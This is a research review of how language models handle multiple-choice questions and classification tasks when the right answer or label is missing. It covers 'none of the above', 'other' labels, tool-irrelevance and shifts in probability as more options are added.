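On questions they had solved every time, GPT-5 picked a wrong option 10.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 19.4%. These models do much better than the 2024 models in the keyed-replacement studies, but mathematics was the easiest subject in those studies too. Kim and Jung also tested two models on 340 MMLU questions from many subjects. Of the questions each model had solved every time, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option on 42.2% and Qwen3-8B on 32.7%.

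Some of those errors may still come from flawed questions. Kim and Jung had already removed 119 of 1,237 mathematics questions because the marked answer was wrong or another option was also right. One, on the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots, listed both 1:04 and 15:60 as options. Removing the 119 questions lowered GPT-5-mini's error rate on solved mathematics questions from 15.7% to 12.8%.

### Taking the least wrong option

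A model can do well on a multiple-choice exam by only ranking the options, without classifying the wrong ones as false. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested this on factual questions from MMLU and a medical exam set. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly in every possible order of the options. They then turned each option into a separate true-or-false question, such as whether the symbol for gold is Ag.

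GPT-4o accepted 95% of the right MMLU options and 27% of the wrong ones, while Llama 3 70B accepted 97% and 58%. A general tendency to agree may explain some of these acceptances, but both models accepted right options much more often than wrong ones.

In a separate test, Wang and colleagues replaced the right option with "none of the above". They did not make the following calculation, which combines the results of the two tests. Suppose a model picks "none of the above" exactly when it would reject all three wrong options if it judged each one separately. GPT-4o rejected 73% of the wrong options. If its three verdicts on a question were independent, it would pick "none of the above" on 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.73 = 39% of questions. If it always accepted all three or rejected all three, it would pick "none of the above" on 73%. It picked it on 60%.

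| Model | All three rejected, if verdicts are independent | All three rejected, if mistakes fall together | Picked "none of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 73% | 60% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29% | 66% | 44% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 20% | 59% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 69% | 24% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7% | 42% | 23% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8% | 44% | 18% |
| Llama 2 13B | 14% | 53% | 17% |

The results for six of the seven models fall between the two figures, so the models' separate judgments of the wrong options could explain most of the failure. The ranges are wide, so this is weak evidence. GPT-3.5's result falls below its range, and it seems to have also had some other reason for avoiding "none of the above".

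Wang and colleagues also took the questions that the models had got wrong and asked the models to list every option that might be correct. The models included the right answer on 79% to 94% of these questions, and in most cases they also included the wrong option they had first chosen. This fits the idea that models treat several options as acceptable and then pick one.

Two other tests in the paper are weaker evidence. In one, average confidence in the most convincing wrong option was 84% to 99% of that in the right one. But the average for wrong options includes only those the model had already accepted, so it was bound to be high. In the other, the team replaced the wrong option a model had chosen with meaningless symbols, and the model then chose the right answer on 31% to 58% of questions. Guessing among the three remaining meaningful options would give 33%.

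### Familiar answers and famous names

Proverbs are a good test of the idea that models match familiar pairs, because a model has probably seen each opening next to its ending many times. Mensa and colleagues wrote four false endings for each proverb. For "Actions speak louder than words", these would be a sound-alike ("prouder than swords"), a literal synonym ("at higher volume compared to speech"), an opposite ("quieter than words") and a truism ("when they do").

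Of o3's 39 wrong choices over three runs, 34 were synonyms and only 2 were sound-alikes. Synonyms also made up 74% of Grok 3's errors and 75% of GPT-4o's. So the stronger models choose by meaning rather than by matching strings of letters. They may pick the synonym because it is closest in meaning to the ending they remember or because it is the least wrong ending, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

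Memorized question-answer pairs can't explain every failure, because models also fail on questions that were never public. On the literature questions in Sánchez Salido and colleagues' private exam data, o3-mini scored barely above chance when the right answer was missing from the options.

In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested how 22 models with public weights, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, respond to famous names. They measured fame by Wikipedia page views. In one version of the test, "none of the above" was correct, and the other options were one very famous name and two obscure ones. The models picked "none of the above" 11% of the time and the famous name 34% of the time.

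Abdallah and colleagues take this as a sign that a preference for popular names overwhelms the models' handling of uncertainty. But there were only four options, so the two obscure names must have received the other 55%, or about 27% each. That is more than twice the share for "none of the above". Fame gave a name a modest advantage over other names, but it can't explain why the models preferred almost any name to "none of the above".

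The team also didn't check which of these questions the models could answer without options. It did check this for a different version, in which the right name was on the list and all three wrong names were more famous. Five models first answered without options and got 35% right on average. On the questions they had answered correctly, they picked the right name from the list only 52% of the time. So models that can answer a question without options may still choose wrongly when the answer is on the list. Since they answered so few questions correctly without options, lack of knowledge could explain much of the failure on the "none of the above" version.

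The paper reports that 99.8% of the errors in this check went to a name more popular than the right one. We can learn little from this figure because every wrong name was more popular by design. A better comparison is accuracy with more famous and less famous wrong names. Llama-3-8B scored nearly the same with both, at 45.5% with the more famous names and 44.9% with the less famous ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 58.7% and 67.3%. Fame seems to mislead some of the stronger models when the right name is on the list, but the team did not test those models on the "none of the above" version.

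Models varied widely on that version. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-7B picked "none of the above" 3.2% of the time, Llama-3-8B 23.2% and DeepSeek-V2-Lite 68.6%. DeepSeek-V2-Lite got only 31.2% right with ordinary options, so it may just tend to pick "none of the above" whether or not it is correct. No version of the test offered that option as a wrong answer, which would have shown whether it does.

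A preference for familiar options could usually improve a model's accuracy. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim, 2026) found that the right answers to three sets of exam questions are more prevalent in Wikipedia than the wrong ones. Always choosing the most prevalent option scored up to 9% above random guessing. Such a preference would not favor a phrase like "none of the above", which names no concept. The study leaves open whether language models have this preference.

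### The instruction to choose

Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, left out the residual option. They gave models simple sums with two wrong answers and told them to respond only with A or B. A model succeeded if it pointed out that neither answer was right or gave the correct sum anyway. In one version of the prompt, they warned that the answer might not be among the options, in another they added nothing, and in a third they told the model to choose an option regardless. *When All Options Are Wrong* (Góral and Wiśnios, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives the last instruction as "You must choose exactly one option".

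| Model | One option right: accuracy | Both wrong, with warning | Both wrong, nothing added | Both wrong, told to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 99% | 0.1% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 100% | 39% | 42% | 18% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 65% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 94.5% | 100% | 42.5% | 91.5% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the clearest case. With one sentence of warning, it went from almost never objecting to almost always objecting, so it could do the sums and tell that both answers were wrong. But the warning had no effect on GPT-4o, and Llama 3.1-405B objected more often when told that it had to choose.

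Góral and colleagues then replaced the wrong numbers with random nouns, so the only answers offered for a sum were words like "chair" or "apple". GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku picked a noun every time, while Llama 3.1-405B and Qwen2-Math-7B always refused. A noun hardly seems like the least wrong answer to a sum, or the nearest match to a remembered answer, so obedience is the best explanation for the first two models' choices.

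The models also followed the instruction to choose in medical questions, where a wrong choice could do harm. But GPT-4o, with no warning in the prompt, rejected 88% of 50 option lists that contained only unsafe or plainly wrong advice, such as mixing bleach with ammonia. So it can override an instruction to choose. Perhaps its safety training taught it to do this for dangerous advice but not for bad arithmetic.

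People, too, sometimes follow an instruction to pick an answer when none of the options is right. Góral and colleagues gave 50 volunteers 27 ordinary sums and 3 trick questions with no right option. On average, the volunteers got 26.5 of the ordinary sums right and caught 2.02 of the trick questions, but 14 people caught none. The paper's statement that over 80% of the volunteers struggled can't be right, because with 14 people at zero, an average of 2.02 requires at least 29 of the others to have caught all three.

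In these tests, a model has to break the required format to object. When "none of the above" is on the list, the model can follow the instruction and still be right, so obedience explains less of why models pass over it. Obedience may still matter indirectly, because a request to pick from a list suggests that the list contains an answer.

Kim and Jung's experiment separates the effect of that suggestion from the effect of the penalty for a wrong answer. Their prompts gave 4 points for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. One set of prompts varied the penalty, while another kept it at 1 point and varied the instruction about when to abstain. The table shows how often models picked a wrong option on questions they had solved every time in the original test.

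| Prompt | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain if no choice is correct; penalty 0.5 | 13.1% | 27.8% | 10.2% |
| Abstain if no choice is correct; penalty 1 | 12.8% | 27.6% | 9.1% |
| Abstain if no choice is correct; penalty 2 | 13.2% | 26.6% | 9.9% |
| Abstain if unsure; penalty 1 | 21.5% | 48.2% | 32.5% |
| Maximize expected score; penalty 1 | 23.5% | 41.1% | 31.2% |

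The size of the penalty made almost no difference. That doesn't prove that the models ignored it. If an option has probability p of being right and the penalty is c, choosing it is worthwhile when

4p > c(1 − p), or p > c / (4 + c).

The three penalties give thresholds of 11%, 20% and 33%. A model should change its choice from one penalty to another only if it gives its most likely option a probability between 11% and 33%. A model that is 80% sure of a wrong option should pick it under all three penalties, and a model that is sure the answer is missing should never pick an option.

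Mentioning that the answer could be missing had a much larger effect, cutting Gemini 3.0 Flash's errors from about 31% to 9%. Telling the models to abstain when unsure improved little on giving them the scoring rule alone, and it made GPT-4.1-mini worse. That would make sense if the models were already confident in their answers. In Tam and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini's confidence hardly fell when the right answer was missing.

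### Do reasoning traces show that models notice?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a trace, before they answer. Mensa and colleagues searched 600 traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 for the true ending of each proverb. The true ending appeared repeatedly in both models' traces, including when the model then chose a false one. The researchers concluded that the models retrieve the true ending but don't detect that it is missing from the answer options.

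Counting mentions can't establish that, and a trace printed in the paper suggests something else. The prompt asked DeepSeek-R1 to complete exactly the Italian version of "all that glitters is not gold", which ends in "quel che luccica". The model recalled the ending and wrote that none of the options had exactly that word. It then wrote that "quel che lucida" was close enough, and that the residual option was unnecessary because two of the others were acceptable. So it noticed that no option matched exactly, but accepted inexact ones despite the instruction.

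Another printed trace shows an error from simple lack of knowledge. Qwen 3 misremembered a proverb about being far from the eyes and far from the heart as ending "close to the heart", and chose that false ending.

In 14 of Qwen 3's 113 wrong answers and 5 of DeepSeek-R1's 87, the model reached the right conclusion in its reasoning trace but gave a different answer.

Models can also notice that their result matches none of the listed options and then try to make it fit. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) describes models that reasoned correctly but, instead of choosing "None of the above" or "Something else", recalculated repeatedly to reach one of the listed numbers. This occurred in about 29% of the multiple-choice outputs from a Gemma model and 14% of those from a Llama model.

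A user can't rely on hesitant language in the trace as a warning either. *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis* (Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2026) studied which phrases in a trace are associated with high confidence in the final answer. In two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, "perhaps" and similar signs of deliberation were associated with higher confidence on ordinary questions whose options included the right answer.

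Reasoning still helps overall. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's score on the proverbs from 46 to 73, and Góral and colleagues report that models objected to wrong sums much more often when they reasoned step by step. Writing out the steps gives a model a chance to work out its own answer before it picks an option. But this doesn't solve the problem, since Kim and Jung's models also reasoned in writing before they made the errors above.

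### Examples and training

Worked examples help some models. Wang and colleagues' prompts included examples whose answer was always "none of the above", which was a strong hint because that option was also always right in the test. On MMLU, GPT-3.5's score rose from 23.7% to 48.5% and GPT-4o's from 60.3% to 68.6%. Llama 3 8B's score hardly changed, and Llama 2 13B's fell from 17.2% to 6.7%. Kadavath and colleagues used examples with varied answers, which did not remove their model's bias.

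Training has a larger effect, though not always in the same direction. Góral and colleagues compared base models, trained only to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions or match human preferences. The table shows how often each version objected to two wrong sums when the prompt contained neither a warning nor an instruction to choose.

| Model | Base | After instruction training | After preference training |
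|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 99% | – | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | – | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80% | – | 39% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 92% | 12% | 100% |

All four models became much more likely to pick a wrong sum after some stage of further training. In DeepSeekMath-7B, preference training then reversed this increase, so preference training does not always make a model obedient. On MMLU questions, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B did not outperform the trained one.

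Chat training can't be the original cause of the bias against a listed "none of the above", because Kadavath and colleagues found that base models avoided the option too. Wang and colleagues suspect that training teaches models to choose the best option but never to treat it as the only correct one. Góral and colleagues suspect the human feedback used in preference training. They checked 50 factual examples from a public Anthropic dataset and found that over 40% of the preferred answers were wrong. Neither team tested its explanation by training a model on different data. Tam and colleagues trained a model on questions with missing answers, and it picked the residual option more often, both when that option was correct and when it wasn't.

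### Which explanations fit which questions

For sums and other calculations, the best explanation is that the instruction implies the answer is on the list. The models can usually work out the answer, and adding a sentence that says it may be missing removes many of the errors. Some errors remain, and the repeated recalculations suggest that a model may give the list more weight than its own result.

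Least-incorrect selection fits best when a wrong option is close to the missing answer, as with the synonyms in the proverbs. Evidence also supports it well on factual exam questions, because models accept many of the same wrong options when they see them alone. A reminder that the answer may be missing should help less on these questions, since the model already accepts a listed option as correct enough. GPT-5-mini had a 42.2% error rate on questions from many subjects with that reminder in the prompt, which is consistent with this.

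Ignorance is still a likely cause of small models' failures on obscure facts, such as the names in Abdallah and colleagues' test. It can't explain failures on the proverbs, or on the mathematics questions that a model had already solved three times. Familiar pairs may help explain the failures on proverbs, but not those on private exams. A name's fame may determine which wrong name a model picks, but the models chose even obscure names more often than "none of the above".

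## How do models use "none" and "other" labels in classification?

A company that sorts customer messages draws up its labels in advance, so it can't make sure that one of them fits every message, the way an exam writer can make sure that every question lists its answer. Suppose a bank sorts messages by intent, meaning what the customer wants, and its labels are "lost card", "declined payment", "forgotten PIN" and "exchange rates". A customer asks how to close the account of a parent who has died. A residual label such as "other" lets the bank's software send the message to someone who will read it, instead of to one of four teams that can't help.

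"Other" is also the right label when a customer writes "Thanks, all sorted now", but for a different reason. This customer isn't asking for anything, while the bereaved customer has a request that the bank's labels don't cover. If many customers make the same request, the bank should add a label for it, but it may not notice the need if "other" mixes those requests with thank-you notes.

Some schemes also have an "unknown" label for items with too little information to classify. Using it is closer to abstaining than to choosing a residual option, because an attack labeled "unknown" may still belong to a listed type, such as bombing.

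*pro-team at LLMs4OL 2026 Tasks Flagship and Reuse* (2026) describes a system that extracts relations between concepts from text without a residual label. To keep the language model from inventing labels, the team allowed it only six, such as "is-a" and "part of". The system scored zero on other kinds of relations in both tasks it entered. The team considers the closed list the most direct explanation, though it couldn't rule out that the benchmark's data contributed. A residual label could have marked the places where none of the six labels fit, though it would not have named the missing relations.

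### Lists with every right choice removed

Munot tested how three decision models, which return a probability for each choice they are given, handle lists with no right choice. The tests used three datasets. In MetaTool, the model picks a software tool for a user's query. In HotpotQA, it picks the passages that support the answer to a question. In ECtHR, it reads the facts of a European Court of Human Rights case and picks the articles of the human rights convention that were violated.

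Some lists held random wrong choices from elsewhere in the dataset, while others held the question's original wrong choices, which are much closer to its subject. For example, the list for the HotpotQA question of whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older has two passages that give the players' birth dates and eight about tennis tournaments. Without the first two, the remaining passages are still about tennis but don't answer the question.

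Munot sent lists with and without "none of the above". The table gives results for Jev, d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions, in that order.

| Wrong choices on the list | Average top probability without "none of the above" | Picked "none of the above" when offered |
|---|---|---|
| Random tools | 0.78 / 0.74 / 0.79 | 95% / 98% / 93% |
| Random passages | 0.58 / 0.49 / 0.71 | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Tools from the original list | 0.80 / 0.77 / 0.78 | – |
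| Passages from the original list | 0.61 / 0.67 / 0.65 | 84% / 88% / 79% |
| Human-rights articles | 0.83 / 0.87 / 0.87 | 37% / 7% / 17% |

The two rows for passages are the cleanest comparison because their questions come from the same dataset. All three models picked "none of the above" every time when the passages were random, but missed it on 12% to 21% of lists when the passages were close to the subject. This fits the idea that models choose the least wrong option, since a passage about Rubin's tournaments is a more plausible wrong answer than one about an unrelated subject. The results with close choices are also a better guide to practice, because a bank's customers who ask for something unlisted will usually still be asking about banking.

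The human-rights results are far lower, but closeness may not be the only reason. The lists come from the 153 cases, out of 1,000, that violated none of the ten listed articles. Since the other 847 did involve a violation, a model that can't predict the outcome from the facts will usually be right if it guesses a violation. Also, no label applies in these 153 cases, whereas the passage lists leave out a right answer that exists. The 7% for d1 therefore reflects the difficulty of predicting a court's decision as well as any reluctance to pick "none of the above".

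Without the residual option, the models' probabilities barely indicated that the right choice was missing. On human-rights cases with exactly one violated article, the expected calibration error was only 1 to 3 percentage points, but on cases with no violated article, the models still gave their top article an average probability of 0.83 to 0.87. Jev gave its top choice among random passages an average of 0.58, but picked "none of the above" whenever that option was available. The 0.58 can only show how a passage compares with the others on the list, not how likely it is to be right.

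GPT-6 Luna Decisions refused to answer 14,420 of the 31,435 lists of random choices (46%), compared with about 4% of the study's ordinary lists. Munot took one refused request and resent it seven times, with one change each time. The model answered when the list included a passage that fit the query, when the query was changed to match a passage already there, or when "none of the above" was available. Refusals may therefore partly substitute for a missing residual option, although one request is very little evidence and the refusals include no explanation. The table's average probabilities for this model cover only the lists it answered.

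A separate test gives a rough limit on the opposite error, picking "None" when a listed choice is right. Munot gave the models 2,795 queries, each with a list of ten tools that included the right one, followed by "None". Jev picked the right tool on 78% to 80% of them, d1 on 69% to 74% and GPT-6 Luna Decisions on 67% to 80%, depending on the tool's position in the list. No model can therefore have wrongly picked "None" on more than about a third of the queries, and the true rates could be much lower because the errors also include picking the wrong tool.

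### Requests outside an assistant's scope

Deußer and colleagues measured both errors more precisely with CLINC150, a set of requests to a virtual assistant. Jev had to choose among 150 intents and an explicit "out-of-scope" option. It correctly labeled 77.6% of the out-of-scope requests, and 94.1% of the requests it labeled out-of-scope were out of scope. It gave the correct intent for 92.1% of the in-scope requests.

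About 1,000 of the 5,500 test requests were out of scope, so these percentages correspond to roughly the following counts.

| | Jev picked an intent | Jev picked "out-of-scope" |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope requests (1,000) | 224 | 776 |
| In-scope requests (4,500) | 4,451 | 49 |

Jev assigned a named intent to 22% of the out-of-scope requests, but gave the residual label to only about 1% of the in-scope requests. It used the residual label for 15% of all requests, although that label was correct for 18%.

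If a company received a smaller proportion of off-list messages, fewer of the messages under "other" would belong there. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 messages, 5% of them fit no label, and the model makes each error at the same rate as in the test. The model would put 112 of the 500 off-list messages under named labels and about 103 ordinary messages under "other". Only 79% of the messages under "other" would then belong there, compared with 94% in the test.

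Overall accuracy can hide poor use of the residual label. Jev scored 89.5% on CLINC150 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.8%, but models with similar accuracy can make the two errors in very different proportions. Jev would still have scored about 75% if it had never picked "out-of-scope" and its other answers had stayed the same.

### Sentences with no relation to find

Text models do much worse on some tests of relation extraction, in which the model reads a sentence that mentions two things, such as a drug and a disease, and labels the relation between them. If the sentence doesn't connect them, the right label is "no relation".

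*Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement* (2025) calls the share of such sentences that a model wrongly labels with a relation its hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = 1 − recall for "no relation"

Recall is the share of a label's items that the model labels correctly. The paper tested a language model and found a hallucination rate of 96.9%, so the model used "no relation" for about 3 in 100 of the sentences where it was the correct label. This is worse than any of Munot's results, but the two studies differ in models and tasks as well as in labels.

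*ANCHOR-RE* (2026) describes sentences that produce this kind of error in biomedical texts. Some contain two terms and a verb that often signals a relation, but don't relate the terms to each other. In others, two terms have parallel roles, such as two outcomes of one cause, and the model links them directly. As with the tennis passages, something in the text supports the wrong answer.

*ANCHOR-RE* adds a second step that checks each proposed relation and can reject it, using rules learned from the model's earlier mistakes. This check reduced false relations for nearly all relation types, and that reduction accounts for most of the system's improvement. Checking one proposed label at a time may help because it doesn't require choosing the label that fits best. However, the check can also reject true relations, so evaluating it also requires measuring how many of those it rejects.

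*Few-Shot Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* (2026) used a dataset in which human annotators labeled a relation "Association" if they couldn't confidently give it a more specific type. The models often chose "Positive", "Negative" or "Bind" instead. Some of those choices may be correct, with the annotators having been more cautious. The paper suggests that the annotation scheme accounts for some of the performance gap between the models and a system trained on the dataset.

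### Requests that no available tool can serve

Chatbots and other AI agents can often call tools, such as a weather service or a flight search. When no tool fits, they should call none. Calling none works like a residual option, but it is usually not on the list of tools.

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports how models handled requests for which no available tool was relevant, using the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a common test of tool use. The best models correctly avoided calling a tool 80.2% of the time on average. Models with public weights did worse, with error rates of up to 37.5%.

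Those scores may overstate how well models recognize that they lack the right tool. The test accepts any text reply without a tool call, so a model could make up a weather report and still pass. *AgentAbstain* (2026) uses a stricter rule: when the available tools can't complete a task, the agent must acknowledge the gap and state that it can't complete the task. A workaround with other tools does not count as an abstention.

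*Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026) suggests that a model might call a tool that can't help because the request happens to contain values that fit the tool's input fields. For example, "Spider-Man" and "Canadian" can fill the fields "game title" and "region" even if the user wants something that the tool doesn't do. The paper argues that most existing tests miss this problem because their irrelevant tools rarely have fields that match the request. If so, those tests resemble Munot's lists of random choices, and models would make more wrong calls with a more realistic set of tools.

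Making a model less likely to call tools can also make it fail to call a tool that it needs. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) found this trade-off when it pushed a model's internal activity away from tool calls on every prompt. The model made fewer calls to tools that didn't exist, but also fewer correct calls.

The researchers did better by intervening only when a detector predicted an error. The detector reads a small number of neurons in the model before the model writes anything. In tests on Qwen3, it scored 0.98 to 1.00 for both unnecessary and missed tool calls, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. This suggests that the model already contains information about whether a call is appropriate when it makes the wrong decision. The test may have been fairly easy, though, because some prompts supplied no tools.

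### Does it help to define the residual label?

Researchers who use models to label texts usually have a codebook, which defines each label and gives rules for choosing between them. Models would plausibly use a residual label, such as "none" or "other", more often and more accurately if the codebook explained when it applies.

Denney and DiGiuseppe provide the best test, although the label they tested was "Unknown" rather than "other". The models classified summaries of 37,709 incidents from the Global Terrorism Database as one of eight types of attack or as "Unknown". Human coders had marked 4,328 of the incidents as "Unknown". One version of the test gave the models only the names of the labels, and another added the codebook, which defines "Unknown" as an attack type that "cannot be determined from the available information". The table shows how many of the 4,328 incidents each model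 labeled "Unknown".

| Model | Names only | With codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0% | 0.6% |

All four models used the "Unknown" label more often with the codebook, but still missed at least 92% of the incidents it applied to. The codebook helped much more with some of the named labels. For assassinations, it raised Jev's recall from 29% to 54% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 28% to 75%. So the models could use a definition, but the definition of "Unknown" had little effect.

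The codebook's definition made Jev use "Unknown" more than five times as often, but there was no sign that it was choosing the right incidents. With the codebook, Jev gave the label to only 0.95% of all incidents, or about 358, and coders had also marked only about 39 of these "Unknown". Jev therefore used the label on about 0.9% of the incidents that coders had marked "Unknown" and about 1% of the rest.

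The codebook also defined the other eight labels and ranked all nine by priority, with "Unknown" last, so this did not test the definition of "Unknown" alone. An experiment that changed only that definition would give a clearer answer.

Models trained on incidents that the coders had already labeled did far better. ConfliBERT, a model specialized in texts about conflict, found 55% of the "Unknown" incidents, and two versions of a Llama model found 32% and 39%. Denney and DiGiuseppe suggest that some of a label's practical meaning comes from examples. Coders may have habits for deciding when a report is too vague to classify, which a one-sentence definition doesn't convey. Training also teaches a model how common each label is.

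Another approach is to drop the residual label, ask a separate yes-or-no question about each named label, and conclude that none applies if every answer is no. Denney and DiGiuseppe's results with Jev suggest that this would also miss many residual items, because the model would seldom answer no for every label. When they asked about each attack type separately, Jev gave a probability of at least 0.5 to an average of 1.76 of the eight named types per incident, while the coders had recorded an average of 0.96.

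These errors matter more when fallback items are more common. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) examines two political science codebooks with different fallback labels. "Other" covers 6.5% of a collection of news reports about political violence in Pakistan. "Descriptive" covers 60.5% of a collection of statements about European summits, where the alternatives are claiming credit, sharing credit and shifting blame. If a model wrongly gave a named label to half of the fallback items, it would lose about 3 percentage points of accuracy on the first collection and 30 on the second. "Descriptive" may also be easier for a model to use than "Other", because it names a recognizable kind of statement.

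### When models use the residual option too readily

Models sometimes choose a "none of the above" option when they have one. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to recommend what a state should do in nuclear policy scenarios. The main test had a fixed list of options for each kind of scenario and no correct answers. To check whether the lists left out anything the models would have recommended, the team reran 17 prompts with an added "None of the above" option, which let a model write its own recommendation.

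The models chose this option in 12 of 64 responses (19%) about escalation in a crisis and in 28 of 72 responses (39%) about other subjects. They chose it most often in arms control (14 of 24 responses), where the only original options were to cooperate or not. All 14 responses proposed cooperating under certain conditions. The escalation scenarios offered five options, so a model was more likely to find one close to what it would recommend.

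Most of the 40 written recommendations combined listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Two experts independently matched each recommendation to the closest option on the original list. For 28 of the 40, at least one expert picked the option that the same model had chosen most often in the main test, and for 20 both did. Some models recommended steps to calm a crisis even though "no escalation" was already on the list. In at least half of the cases, models seem to have used "none of the above" for a modified version of a listed option.

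Without correct answers, nobody can calculate how often the models overused the option. A government adviser might also reject a choice limited to cooperating or not cooperating, and conditional cooperation is a sensible addition. But anyone who counted these responses as evidence of missing options would overestimate how much the lists left out.

The space for a written answer probably made the option more attractive, because choosing it let the model give a more detailed answer, whereas choosing "none of the above" in an exam means not naming one. Jensen and colleagues did not test the option without the writing space, and 17 prompts are too few to show how the effect varies between models. The written answers would still be useful to a company with a list of labels. A bank, for example, could use them to tell whether a request needs a new label or only a small change to an existing one.

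## What happens to the probabilities when more options are listed?

If the bank adds a label for closing a dead customer's account, the probability of "other" should fall for those requests, because they now have their own label. It should stay the same for a mortgage request, which still has no matching label. Any change for the mortgage request would therefore come only from competition with the new label. Munot removed the right answer from a list, which doesn't isolate this effect because it also changes which answer is correct.

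### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is the condition that adding or removing an option does not change the odds between the other options. If a model gives a flat battery 40% and "other" 20%, the odds are two to one, and adding another cause to the list should not change that ratio.

IIA holds if every option has a fixed score that doesn't depend on the list, and the model divides each score by the total. Suppose the scores on the original list add up to V, and a new option has score n. Its probability is

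p = n / (V + n)

An old option with score s goes from s / V to

s / (V + n) = (s / V) × V / (V + n) = (s / V) × (1 − p)

Every old option shrinks by the same factor, 1 − p, and "other" shrinks with them.

The list for the car that won't start has four named causes and "other". Suppose we add "a punctured tire", and a model with fixed scores gives it some probability. A puncture can't stop an engine from starting, so "other" never covered it. The last column shows the list after 27 impossible causes have been added, each with the same score as the puncture. All numbers are invented.

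| Option | Score | Original list | With the puncture | With 27 impossible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat battery | 36 | 40% | 36% | 10% |
| Starter motor | 18 | 20% | 18% | 5% |
| Empty tank | 9 | 10% | 9% | 2.5% |
| Ignition switch | 9 | 10% | 9% | 2.5% |
| Other | 18 | 20% | 18% | 5% |
| Added causes | 10 each | – | 10% | 75% in total |

The battery is still the top choice at the end, so the model's accuracy hasn't changed, but its confidence in the battery has fallen from 40% to 10% and its residual probability from 20% to 5%. Accuracy, confidence and residual probability can therefore change separately, and a study that measures one may show nothing about the others.

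A test of IIA can show whether an option's score depends on the rest of the list, but not whether the model's judgment is good. The model in the table satisfies IIA perfectly and still loses three quarters of its residual probability to impossible causes. A sensible model, meanwhile, breaks IIA when a new option names a real cause that "other" used to cover, because it takes the probability for that cause from "other" alone.

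### The pre-registered test on Jev

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju ran such a test on version 1.13 of Jev in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026). They pre-registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, and made 299,463 calls. The texts came from two sets of user requests, BANKING77 and CLINC150, and a set of news articles. For each text, they found the wrong label that Jev rated highest (the rival). They asked Jev to choose between the right label and the rival, then added a third option and measured how far the odds between the first two moved.

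The team measured the movement in nats, units of the natural log of the odds. A shift of 1 nat multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7, and a shift of 0.3 nats raises a probability of 70% to about 76% or lowers it to about 63%. Jev's answers to identical calls vary slightly, so the team repeated the calls and subtracted that variation. They measured shifts only on the texts where both labels had a probability of at least 5%, which were about a quarter of the total.

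The typical shift in the table is the root mean square of the shifts for the two sets of requests. A positive average shift favors the right label. The last two columns are for BANKING77.

| Added option | Typical shift (nats) | Average shift (nats) | Probability it took | Top choice changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label from an unrelated subject | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Random label from the same set | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 | 0.1% | 5.8% |
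| Label similar to the right one | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| Label similar to the rival | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of the rival | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 | 10.4% | 14.7% |

The unrelated label gives the clearest violation. It received about 0.1% of the probability, so with fixed scores the probabilities of the other two labels would have been multiplied by 0.999, and the odds between them would have stayed the same. Instead, the odds typically moved by about a fifth, up for some texts and down for others. Most of these shifts were too small to change Jev's answer.

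Adding a paraphrase of the rival label changed the probabilities in a way that fixed scores would not allow, but the change may be an improvement. Before the addition, the right label averaged 65.6% and the rival 34.4%. If the paraphrase had the same fixed score as the rival, the right label would have dropped to about 49%. It averaged 64.0%, while the rival fell to 23.6% and the paraphrase received 12.4%. Almost all of the paraphrase's probability therefore came from the rival.

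None of the five added options was a choice like "other" or "none of the above", and the team had removed CLINC150's out-of-scope requests. The results show that the odds between two named labels depend on the rest of the list, but not whether "other" would gain or lose probability as options are added.

#### Doubling the list

The team also lengthened the list step by step to 255 options. When they padded it with unrelated labels, the typical shift was 0.26 nats at 4 options, 0.53 at 16, 0.83 at 64 and 1.02 at 255. When they used labels from the same set until these ran out, the shifts at the same lengths were 0.26, 0.42, 0.60 and 0.80. Across both kinds of padding, each doubling of the list added about 0.13 to the average squared shift, with no sign of leveling off.

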